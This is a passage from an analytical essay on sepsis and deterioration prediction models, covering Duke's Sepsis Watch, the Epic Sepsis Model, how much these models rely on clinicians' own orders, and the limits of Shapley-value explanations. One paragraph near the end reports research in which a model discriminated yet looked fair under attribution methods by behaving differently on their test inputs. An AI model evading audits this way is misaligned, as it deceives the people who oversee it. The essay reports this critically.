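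The comparison is a fair argument that a nurse need not understand a neural network's weights before acting on a red card. Someone who knows that one red card in five is right can use the cards sensibly. But staff must then know the error rates, and the interviews suggest that they had not absorbed them. The team had taught staff about the model's overall performance, yet both nurses and physicians said they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid.

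Laboratory tests also differ from Sepsis Watch because somebody understands how they work. If a lactate result looks wrong, the laboratory can suggest a reason, such as the sample standing too long before analysis. A physician who doubted a red card had nobody to ask why the model had produced it. Sendak and Futoma's team accept that users of such a network cannot reliably understand how its inputs relate to its output.

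The blood-culture story points to a deeper problem, which is that a risk card can reflect the physician's own suspicion. A laboratory test is useful because its result does not depend on what the doctor already suspects. If a physician thinks a feverish patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, the odds are 1 to 4. A positive result on a test that comes back positive four times as often in patients with sepsis as in patients without it would multiply those odds by four, to 4 to 4, a 50% chance. But if the physician orders cultures to be safe and a red card follows every culture order, the card is equally common with and without sepsis among patients with cultures ordered. It multiplies the odds by one, and the chance stays at 20%. A physician who treats the card as independent evidence counts the same suspicion twice.

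The card's value probably lies between these extremes, and a physician cannot tell where without knowing how much the model relies on clinicians' own actions. The developers had good reason to include those actions, since they made predictions more accurate. But an input can improve a model's accuracy across all patients and still make its alerts less informative to the doctor whose actions it records.

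Finally, the comparison with a laboratory depends on regulators. Sendak and Futoma's team describe the rules for machine learning in healthcare as "nascent", and the developers worked with officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic medical device. The tool did not go through the kind of outside checks that let doctors trust a laboratory, so Duke had to set up its own, including an external board to monitor safety.

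### "The human body is a black box"

Another part of the defence is that doctors routinely work without full explanations. Elish quotes a researcher on the team objecting that people call machine learning a black box when "the human body is a black box!" Nobody fully understands how sepsis develops, and specialists who review the same cases often disagree about which patients had it. Some members of the team thought that people who ask for an interpretable model really want to know what causes the illness, and that no model could provide this.

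A physician who asks why a patient is at high risk probably does sometimes want to hear about the patient rather than the model. But the cause of an illness is different from the cause of a score, and not knowing the first doesn't excuse not knowing the second. The Royal College of Physicians made NEWS2 without a theory of deterioration, and any nurse can still explain a total of 6. Likewise, it is possible to find out whether a culture order raises a patient's score without fully understanding the biology of sepsis.

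Elish uses an example from earlier research to show why understanding a model can matter. A model of deaths from pneumonia rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better, and the model had learned the result of that extra care. Its predictions matched the records, but if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients' risk low. Neither a list of the patient's symptoms and test results nor a test on more records from the same hospitals would have revealed the error.

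The way doctors treat sepsis gives the developers a stronger argument. The recommended steps are largely the same whatever the source of the infection, so a physician who knows a patient has sepsis can start treatment without knowing what caused it. Elish contrasts this with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood and the treatment depends on the cause. A warning of cardiogenic shock without a reason would be much less useful.

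However, four times out of five, a patient with a red card has something other than sepsis, such as a flare-up of lung disease, which needs different treatment. The physician still has to work out what the patient has, and the results and notes that the nurse read out were probably more useful for that than any explanation of the network. The argument therefore supports Duke's decision to show staff facts about the patient, but it gives no reason to leave the model unexamined.

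### Local testing and personal trust

The developers' third claim is that they earned trust by other means. They tested the network on Duke patients, and it consistently found more cases of sepsis early than the other methods they compared it with. For three months before the launch, it ran on live data without staff acting on its output. Nurses and physicians helped choose the inputs, the threshold and the layout. A committee of senior staff met monthly to deal with complaints, and the developers discussed switching the tool off if it did not improve care. The whole effort took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

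Elish found that the researchers distinguished proving *that* a model works from proving *how* it works, and felt obliged to be stricter about the first because they could not offer the second. The technical lead said no amount of relationship-building would have won trust if the network had performed worse than its rivals.

This is the most persuasive part of the defence, and the interviews partly support it. The nurses, who had one-to-one training and regular reports on the programme's results, trusted the tool. The emergency physicians, who had presentations at staff meetings and calls from nurses they had never met, trusted it less. Several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the tool had caught. They wanted evidence that the tool was right, which would have helped even without any explanation of the network.

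But this kind of trust depends on where people built it. According to the facts sheet, Duke licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019, and any new hospital should test it on its own patients first. A buyer would get the software without the committee, the silent period or the colleagues who had helped to design it. The developers define trust as a belief that the system is appropriate and accurate, but a popular colleague can also create that belief about a bad tool.

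### Would an explanation at the bedside have helped?

Sendak and Futoma's team add that clinicians may not want model explanations at all, because these would draw their attention from patients to the technology. But Sandhu and colleagues report that some physicians working with Sepsis Watch wanted to know why and how the model had made its prediction, and that physicians asked nurses, who had no answer.

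In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make a broader case for interpretable models, against the objection that choosing them over more accurate opaque ones leads to avoidable deaths. They argue that patients benefit from a prediction only if clinicians interpret it well and act on it, so a less accurate model that clinicians can understand may do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. At Duke, nurses held back calls and physicians discounted alerts, as one would expect if they are right. But four out of five alerts were false alarms, which would make physicians sceptical with or without an explanation, and nobody ran a version of Sepsis Watch with an interpretable model to compare.

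The team did accept a slightly less accurate model to save engineering effort. It left out of the first version a second statistical model that estimated values between a patient's irregular measurements, with minimal reduction in performance. The team could in principle have accepted a similar loss for a model that staff could read, though the loss might have been larger.

*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) warns that methods for explaining a network afterwards typically fit a second, simpler model to imitate the first one's outputs. The resulting reasons may not reflect how the network reached its score, and they can differ for patients who are nearly alike. Doctors may wrongly think they understand the model. The warning supports Duke's choice of an honest "no rationale" over a list of reasons that might have been wrong. It does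 not apply to models simple enough to read directly, which the paper treats separately.

The developers concede part of the philosophers' point. They conclude that clinical decisions need an explanation even though a model's output does not, and that getting from the output to the decision takes a lot of work. At Duke, nurses did that work. This arrangement seems reasonable for a tool whose red cards only prompt a nurse to read a record and make a call. It would be much harder to defend if the score triggered antibiotics directly, or if the hospital later removed the nurse from the process.

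### What became of the trial

A hospital that asks staff to trust a model because it works owes them evidence that it does. Babic and colleagues likewise want regulators to rely more on clinical trials than on explanations. Duke registered a trial of Sepsis Watch in August 2018 (NCT03655626). A copy of the record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group, and gives no results. Another copy, trials.co's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* (2018), lists the last update as July 2019. Duke does not appear to have published the outcomes in a journal since then.

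The available figures are partial. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports a 2019 conference talk in which a manager on the project said that Duke had completed the SEP-1 steps for an average of 28% of patients between 2016 and autumn 2018, and for 63% in the following six months. HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis* (2023) says the rate rose from 31% to 68% at the same hospital, and that deaths from sepsis fell from 8% to 5.5% across Duke's three hospitals. HIMSS is a health-technology association, and the document promotes HIMSS's own rating scheme, which Duke was using.

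The baseline is uncertain. Sendak and Ratliff's team looked at patients who developed sepsis between March and August 2018, before the launch, and found that 51% had received antibiotics, a lactate test and cultures within three hours. The lower figures probably come from the official measure, which has more steps and uses a sample of records. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the baseline used. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, wrongly presents some of these pre-launch figures as evidence of improvement.

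Even a real improvement would be hard to credit to the network. Everyone in the trial got Sepsis Watch, so the only comparison is with earlier patients, and a nurse began following up on unfinished treatment steps the day the network went live. That follow-up would raise completion rates with black cards alone. Completing the steps may not save lives either. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research in which patients whose care met the SEP-1 standard were no more likely to survive, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and case complexity.

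The fall in the death rate could also come from recognising more mild cases. Suppose that eight of every 100 patients with recognised sepsis die. If a new tool leads doctors to recognise another 45 mild cases in patients who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls to eight in 145, or 5.5%, without the tool saving anyone. There is no evidence that this happened at Duke, but a before-and-after comparison of death rates cannot rule it out.

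*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, also a before-and-after study, reports on another deep-learning tool, used in two emergency departments in San Diego. After the tool was introduced, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and completion of the treatment steps rose by 5 points. Its authors believed the study was the first to link live use of a deep-learning model to better outcomes for patients with sepsis. It appeared more than five years after Duke switched on Sepsis Watch.

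### After the pilot

Duke still extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019, and the HIMSS document describes it as in use across the whole system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a separate community health system. This is the local check that the facts sheet calls for. A test on past records can measure how well the model ranks another hospital's patients, but not whether physicians there would take the calls seriously.

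Duke has since built a tool for general deterioration, which went live in May 2025. Every 20 minutes it estimates the risk for patients on wards between ordinary and intensive care, and it pages a nurse if the risk passes a threshold. The page gives the patient's number and bed, the risk category, and the time of the calculation. Nurses then review the record, much as the Sepsis Watch nurses had taught themselves to do. In an update in April 2026, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed both tools, said it was considering flags for recognised clinical patterns, to suggest why a patient might be getting worse. Unlike sepsis, deterioration has many causes with different treatments, so nurses have more need to know the likely cause. The flags would describe the patient's condition, but nurses would still not know how the model had arrived at a rating of "HIGH".

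## What does a patient's risk profile leave hidden about the model?

Two models can give a patient the same risk score for different reasons, and her risk profile will look the same whichever model the hospital uses. The invented patient on the surgical ward has high lactate, fast breathing and a fever. Suppose a doctor has now ordered blood cultures as well.

Two hospitals each use a logistic regression to estimate the risk of sepsis. The patient and the weights below are invented. Each model starts from −4, adds the weight of every input that is present, and turns the total, t, into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

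| Input | Weight in model A | Weight in model B |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast breathing | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Blood culture order | 0 | 2.4 |

Both scores total −1 for this patient, a risk of 27%. Staff in either hospital would see the same number and the same three results in red, and the scores would differ only if the inputs changed.

| Patient | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
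|---|---|---|
| All three signs and a culture order | 27% | 27% |
| All three signs, no culture order | 27% | 3% |
| Culture order only | 2% | 17% |

Model A's score depends on the patient's signs of illness. Model B's score depends mostly on whether the doctor ordered cultures, so it largely reflects what the doctor already suspected. The profile does not show this difference because it lists facts about the patient, which are the same in both hospitals. Listing the culture order would not help, because it would appear on both screens even though it adds nothing to Model A's score and accounts for most of Model B's.

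This matters most for the patient in the second row, who is ill but not yet suspected of having sepsis. Model A would flag her at any threshold up to 27%, while model B would rate her as safe until a doctor became worried. The Duke physician who thought blood cultures weighed heavily in Sepsis Watch was worried about a model like B.

The usual checks on a model can miss this problem. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish it from data leakage, in which a model is tested with information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. A culture order is already in the record when the software calculates the score, so model B would pass a leakage check and might have an excellent AUROC. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and records of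 staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published results of models that used the full record. Deleting orders from the inputs may not solve the problem, since a worried nurse also measures a patient's pulse more often.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A profile shows the score beside the abnormal results, which makes the results look like extra support for the score. Suppose a clinician sees 27%, notices the high lactate, fast breathing and fever, and treats them as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the combination is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. A risk of 27% is odds of about 0.37 to 1, and multiplying by 4 gives about 1.48 to 1, or a risk of 60%.

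But the score already includes those three signs. If the model is well calibrated for patients like her, her risk is still 27%, and the clinician has more than doubled the estimate by counting the same evidence twice. This is true of both models. Model B gives the signs little weight, but its 27% is still the estimate for a patient who has them.

A clinician can reasonably raise a risk estimate because of something the model did not have, such as a rigid abdomen or a daughter's remark that her mother seems confused. Some facts on the screen may also be missing from the model. NEWS2 does not use lactate, so a nurse who sees a raised lactate beside a NEWS2 total has a reason to worry more than the total suggests. If the score comes from a model that already uses lactate, the same result is not a reason to raise the estimate further. Unless the profile marks which facts are inputs, staff cannot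 know which case applies.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mistake in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the chance of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so its predictions overlapped with what the radiologists could see for themselves, and it lacked the other patient information. The researchers explained this to the participants beforehand.

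The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance, while showing them the clinical history did. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that too little weight alone would still leave people better off with the AI than without it, but that ignoring the overlap between its prediction and their own reading can make its advice harmful in some cases.

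The researchers used past cases and judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. They tested radiologists rather than ward staff with a risk profile. The overlap could easily be greater on a ward, though, because a profile may list the same results that went into the score.

### The Epic Sepsis Model before doctors had acted

The best-known real case that resembles model B is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is separate from Epic's deterioration index. It is a logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time excluding more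 of the later scores. The last calculation used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which they took as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness.

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
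| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a treatment order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Even a test that uses only scores from before the criteria were met therefore credits the model for scores produced after a doctor had acted.

The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when only scores from before the blood culture order were used. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this as the model giving higher scores to 53% of the patients who got sepsis. That is a loose reading, because an AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without.

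The model's reliance on doctors explains only part of the fall, because earlier predictions are also harder when the record holds less data. Kamran and colleagues tested this with their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The method may also have lowered both models' figures. The researchers gave each patient the highest score reached before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, so they had few scores to choose from, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days. Yang and colleagues point out that a cut-off changes which patients and moments are compared, so the drop does not directly measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement.

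This version's results varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the median warning time in two county emergency departments in 2023 was zero minutes.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees and fitted to each hospital's own records, and it does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Counting only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90. Among the sepsis cases the model caught, its median lead over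 clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of its flags were correct. However, the hospitals were already using the model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis and so made the model look more accurate.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They report that, under their main definition of sepsis, its AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. This is weak evidence, because that definition already dates the start of sepsis from the culture or antibiotics, so a cut-off at the same moment could hardly change the result. The small fall under a different definition,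 based on vital signs and organ dysfunction, is better evidence.

The result was different for lactate orders. Before the first order, the AUROC for the main definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. This may mean that the model relies on lactate tests, or that patients who get the test are more alike and so harder to rank. A measure of precision rose while the AUROC fell, which fits the second explanation.

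The second version therefore looks much less like model B than the first does. But its inputs still include medicines and procedures, and good average accuracy before doctors act does not show why a particular patient on a ward has a high score. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

Fitting the model to each hospital also means that the example of two models can occur in practice. Hospitals that buy the same product, under the same name, can end up with different models. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A nurse who moved between them would need to relearn what a score of 25 means, and a patient's results would not show the difference.

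### What the score predicts

A score labeled "sepsis" can also leave unclear which definition of sepsis the model is predicting. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model's AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. Hospitals that test their tools against different definitions may therefore reach different conclusions about how well the tools work.

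Doctors' behaviour affects the recorded outcome as well as the inputs. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis would count as not having it. A model fitted to such labels partly predicts who will get treated, and it could give a low score to the kind of patient doctors tend to miss. Her profile would show her abnormal results accurately, but it would not show that the model had learned from records that labelled patients like her as not having sepsis.

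### A risk factor that lowered the risk

The pneumonia model that Elish used as an example, which rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk because they had received more intensive care, came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project in detail. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

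The team found the asthma problem only because it was also testing a method that produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The neural networks had learned from the same records, so the team assumed that they contained the same pattern. It could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it chose logistic regression instead because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks held. The logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but people could see and change that weight.

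About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected the same cause, earlier and more intensive care, but did not prove it.

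The risk profile of a patient with asthma would list "asthma" among her diagnoses, and most clinicians would assume that it had raised the score. Suppose the patient's other inputs give a risk of 10%. An invented weight of +0.5 for asthma would raise the risk to 15%, and a weight of −0.5 would lower it to 6%. A doctor who sees 6% next to "asthma" may conclude that the risk is low despite the asthma, when it is low partly because the model gives asthma a negative weight. Doctors would be unlikely to notice the error from one such patient, since her other results could explain a low score. A model facts sheet could warn them about the negative weight, but a table of recent results cannot.

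### Missing and late data

A missing test result can matter as much as a recorded one, but a profile that lists only available results won't show its effect. In the pneumonia data, hospital records stored 0 for many tests that staff had not done or had assumed to be normal. One was blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model predicted a lower risk for patients with a 0. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. But the model would lower the score in the same way if staff had forgotten to send the sample.

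The second version of the Epic model has a different gap. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. When Wong and colleagues followed this advice, they excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the four health systems, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. If a hospital shows the early scores anyway, a patient's profile might contain a full set of vital signs and look complete despite the missing blood count.

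Results also arrive late. Yang and colleagues note that hours can pass between taking a sample, getting the laboratory's result and seeing it in the record, and that creatinine, another kidney test, can rise hours or days after the kidneys begin to fail. A lactate of 2.9 that reached the screen at two o'clock may reflect the patient's condition at noon. The score can also be out of date. If the profile refreshes immediately but the software calculates the score once an hour, a new lactate of 1.4 can appear beside a score based on the old one. A reader would think the score was still high after taking the improvement into account.

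### Patients the model has rarely seen

A risk score looks equally certain whether the model learned from thousands of similar patients or from none. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal or near-normal pulse as 0. The invented patient's pulse is 104. If a hospital fed that number into the model from its monitors, the model would score her using a part of its heart-rate curve for which it had no patients. Her profile would correctly show a pulse of 104, but it would not show that the model had no data in that range.

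The pneumonia model's predicted risk drops for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues think this drop is probably not real, because there were so few patients older than 95. Their graph shows wide error bars at those ages, but a patient's risk profile would show only "age 101" and a score.

Less extreme differences are more common. In Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, the Epic model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline partly to the patients being more alike, since it is harder to rank people who are all very ill. For patients admitted after a planned operation, the group closest to our invented patient, the results depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.84 with the definition used to train the model, but only 0.60 with one that requires longer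 treatment with antibiotics. The second figure rests on 199 cases, but even its upper estimate was 0.64. A surgeon would want to know this before acting on a score, but no single patient's results can show how well the model has performed for a group of patients.

### When the screen does give a wrong score away

A profile can expose a bad score when the data on it are plainly wrong. If the screen shows a heart rate of 0 for a patient who is sitting up and talking, the nurse knows at once that an input is wrong. A table of model weights would not have helped her, because the weights may be fine. This check works only if the display shows the values the model received. If the screen took the pulse from the bedside monitor while the model received 0 from another field, the profile would look normal and hide the fault.

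An empty profile can also be a clue. If the invented patient had normal results and a culture order, model B would give her 17% with nothing in red beside it, which would suggest that the score came from something not on the screen. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, describe a similar case in which a model flags a patient who looks stable. The model may have picked up an early change that staff have missed, or it may be responding to something irrelevant, such as a list of medicines that resembles those of patients with sepsis. They argue that whether to step up care depends on which it is. The mismatch gives the clinician a reason to ask, but not enough information to decide.

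A nurse who spots a wrong entry on the screen still can't tell how much it changed the score. Suppose the invented patient has no fever, and the recorded temperature of 38.3 °C belongs to the woman in the next bed. The nurse can be sure that the 27% is wrong, but not whether the score should be 14%, as model A would give, or 23%, as model B would. She can correct the entry and wait for the new score, and the size of the drop would be her first information about the model itself.

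## Which displays do explain the model?

Some displays are designed to give information about the model, so users don't have to correct a wrong entry to get it. An additive score can show its entire calculation, feature attribution divides the credit for one score among the inputs, and a what-if control lets the user change an input and see the resulting score. Researchers have also begun using language models to write explanations, but these may not describe how the score was calculated.

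### Additive scores

An additive score gives each input a fixed number of points and sums them. A screen that shows the points, as the NEWS2 chart does, shows the whole model, so the explanation must be faithful. This works only if the screen shows the points. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* reports that nurses trained in Q-ADDS, a points-based early warning score from Queensland, complained that nobody at their hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores.

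The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predicted which emergency patients the Mayo Clinic would admit. On the same 183,789 visits, a gradient-boosted model had an AUROC of 0.870 and a logistic regression had 0.802. The researchers did little to tune the logistic regression, so the true gap may be smaller.

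One way to narrow the gap is to use AI to build the simple model. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method from the University of California, San Francisco. It uses an AI agent, a language model that can run statistical software. The agent read emergency department notes about children with head injuries, proposed yes/no questions, and fitted a model that used five of them to predict traumatic brain injury. Clinicians and data scientists then reviewed the questions and weights, changed the agent's instructions and ran the process again.

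| Round | Some of the five weights | What the team noticed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brain bleed 1.74; note mentions a coma score 1.23 | Staff usually learn of a bleed from the scan that the model is meant to help them decide on | 0.92, or 0.88 without the affected patients |
| 2 | Normal coma score at age 2 or over 1.50 | A reassuring sign raised the risk | 0.90 |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34 | The AUROC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | 0.90 |
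| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58; normal gait −0.22; headache 0.25; head trauma 0.08 | Performance was closer across campuses, at 0.93 and 0.86 | 0.91 |

A child with a reported head injury who lost consciousness, has a headache and walks normally gets 1.58 + 0.25 + 0.08 − 0.22 = 1.69, plus a constant that is the same for every child. The brain-bleed problem was one line in a list of five here, but it could easily have gone unnoticed in a neural network with an AUROC of 0.92.

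After round 2, the team required each weight to have the sign that the language model expected from medical knowledge. A rule like this would have stopped the pneumonia model from giving asthma a negative weight, though it could also exclude a true but surprising finding. Either way, the display stays faithful because the rule changes the model itself, not just what is displayed.

The model is less transparent than five weights suggest, because a language model reads the notes and answers the questions. If it misreads a note, a wrong answer goes into the sum. A clinician can check the answers against the child, which is much easier than checking a neural network. PECARN, the standard rule for deciding which children need a scan, reached an AUROC of only 0.75 on the same notes. That comparison needs care because AUROC measures how well a rule ranks children, whereas PECARN's designers wanted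 it to miss as few injuries as possible.

Yan (2026) used AI in another way, to improve a model of which people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland would have a fall or related injury within a year. Yan started with a Cox model, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a multiple of a baseline rate. Yan then fitted a more complex model, a random survival forest, to the same records and used Shapley values to see which inputs it relied on and where their effects were curved or depended on each other. Based on this, Yan dropped 15 of the Cox model's 59 candidate inputs and added some curves and interactions. The chance of ranking two people correctly rose only from 0.715 to 0.719. The method helped more when Yan started from all 409 available inputs, raising that chance from 0.713 to 0.722 and cutting the number of fitted parameters from 423 to 129.

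Clinicians would see the Cox model and not the forest, so a misleading Shapley value could lead to a worse Cox model but not to a false explanation. However, the main version still has 44 inputs, and the effect of age depends on whether the person has had a stroke. A computer could display every term accurately, but clinicians would not add them up at the bedside.

### Dividing the credit between two inputs

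Hospitals that keep a complex model usually use feature attribution, most often Shapley values, to explain it. Suppose a model has two inputs, raised lactate and low blood pressure. It gives a risk of 2% to a patient with neither, 6% with raised lactate only, 8% with low blood pressure only, and 30% with both. A patient with both is 28 percentage points above the 2% baseline, and the software divides those points between the two inputs.

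The software starts from the 2% and adds the inputs one at a time. The credit an input gets depends on when it is added, so its Shapley value is the average credit it gets over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30 − 6 = 24 |
| Blood pressure first | 30 − 8 = 22 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Average | 13 | 15 |

The two averages sum to 28, so a display can show them as bars that lead from the baseline risk to the patient's score. On their own, the inputs add 4 and 6 points. The other 18 appear only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. Three inputs have six orders in which to add them, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so software uses shortcuts. The shortcut is exact for models built from decision trees, but for other models software often has to estimate the values from a sample.

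If the patient's lactate were normal, the score would be 8%, not the 17% that a reader could easily infer from "lactate +13". The bars also don't identify the model. A purely additive model that gave 15% for raised lactate alone and 17% for low blood pressure alone would produce the same 13 and 15 for this patient, but the model shown here gives 6% and 8% in those cases.

Even so, the bars give information about the model that a patient risk profile does not. Shapley values would distinguish the two invented sepsis models, since the culture order would get no credit in model A and most of the credit in model B. In Brown and colleagues' model, Shapley values showed that the most influential input was the urgency level assigned by the triage nurse, so the nurse should not treat a high score as an independent second opinion.

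### Baselines and correlated inputs

The 2% baseline in the example belongs to a patient with neither sign. If the software instead compared the patient with a typical intensive care patient whose blood pressure was already low, the baseline would be 8%, and lactate would get all 22 points and low blood pressure none. Both lists would be correct, but a clinician who saw only the bars could not tell which baseline the software had used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers fail to state the baseline or present their result as the only right one.

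Correlated inputs raise a harder problem. To work out the risk "without lactate", the software has to substitute other lactate values, which it can draw from any past patients or only from those who resemble this one in the inputs already added. Suppose that a model ignores lactate, but patients with raised lactate often have low blood pressure, which the model does use. Drawing from any patients gives lactate no credit, but drawing from similar patients gives it some, because a raised lactate makes low blood pressure more likely.

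Shapley values that give no credit to variables the model doesn't use seem better for explaining what it computes, and Sarpong and Commey recommend this method as the default for tabular data. Its drawback is that the model must score combinations of values that hardly ever occur in real patients, where its output may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey point out that this method and the one that does credit such variables can give very different values for the same input, so a Shapley value reported without its method is incomplete.

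Brown and colleagues warn that credit can also move between correlated inputs from one patient to the next, or when developers retrain the model. In one of their examples, a 97-year-old has a 90% predicted chance of admission, and the main contributors include a breathing rate of 16, which they call elevated. But 16 was the median for the patients admitted that year, and it scores no points on NEWS2. The bar may describe the model correctly, but it would be a poor reason to worry about the patient's breathing.

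### When methods disagree

Shapley values are one of several attribution methods, and these methods often disagree about the same score from the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the same order of importance, and 0 means no relation. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the conflicts to how methods treat interactions between inputs and the distribution of those inputs. Two methods may therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they use different baselines or divide up different quantities, such as a probability and its logarithm.

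In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed alerts to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger an early warning score. For one patient, two explanation methods listed entirely different top factors. The leading factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the warning, while none of the other method's factors did.

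The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was right. That is sensible if the alert only sends someone to examine the patient, but the study used only correct alerts, so it does not show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false one. The match with the later vital sign also does not show which method was more faithful, because the model made its prediction hours earlier and may have relied on something else. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility.

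Different models can also reach the same predictions in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models from different families, such as linear and tree models, got different attributions even when their predictions agreed. These differences aren't errors in the attributions, because the models work differently. But if a hospital changes its model, the reasons on the screen could change even when patients' scores stay the same.

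A developer could also exploit weaknesses in these methods. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated on real data but looked fair under two common attribution methods. It did this by behaving differently on the unrealistic test cases that these methods rely on. A hospital should therefore not treat a vendor's attributions as an audit.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

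Even a perfectly faithful Shapley value describes the model, not the patient's body. In the pneumonia model, asthma would get a negative value. This would be a valuable warning that the model has learned the effect of extra care, but read as a fact about the patient, it would mean that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

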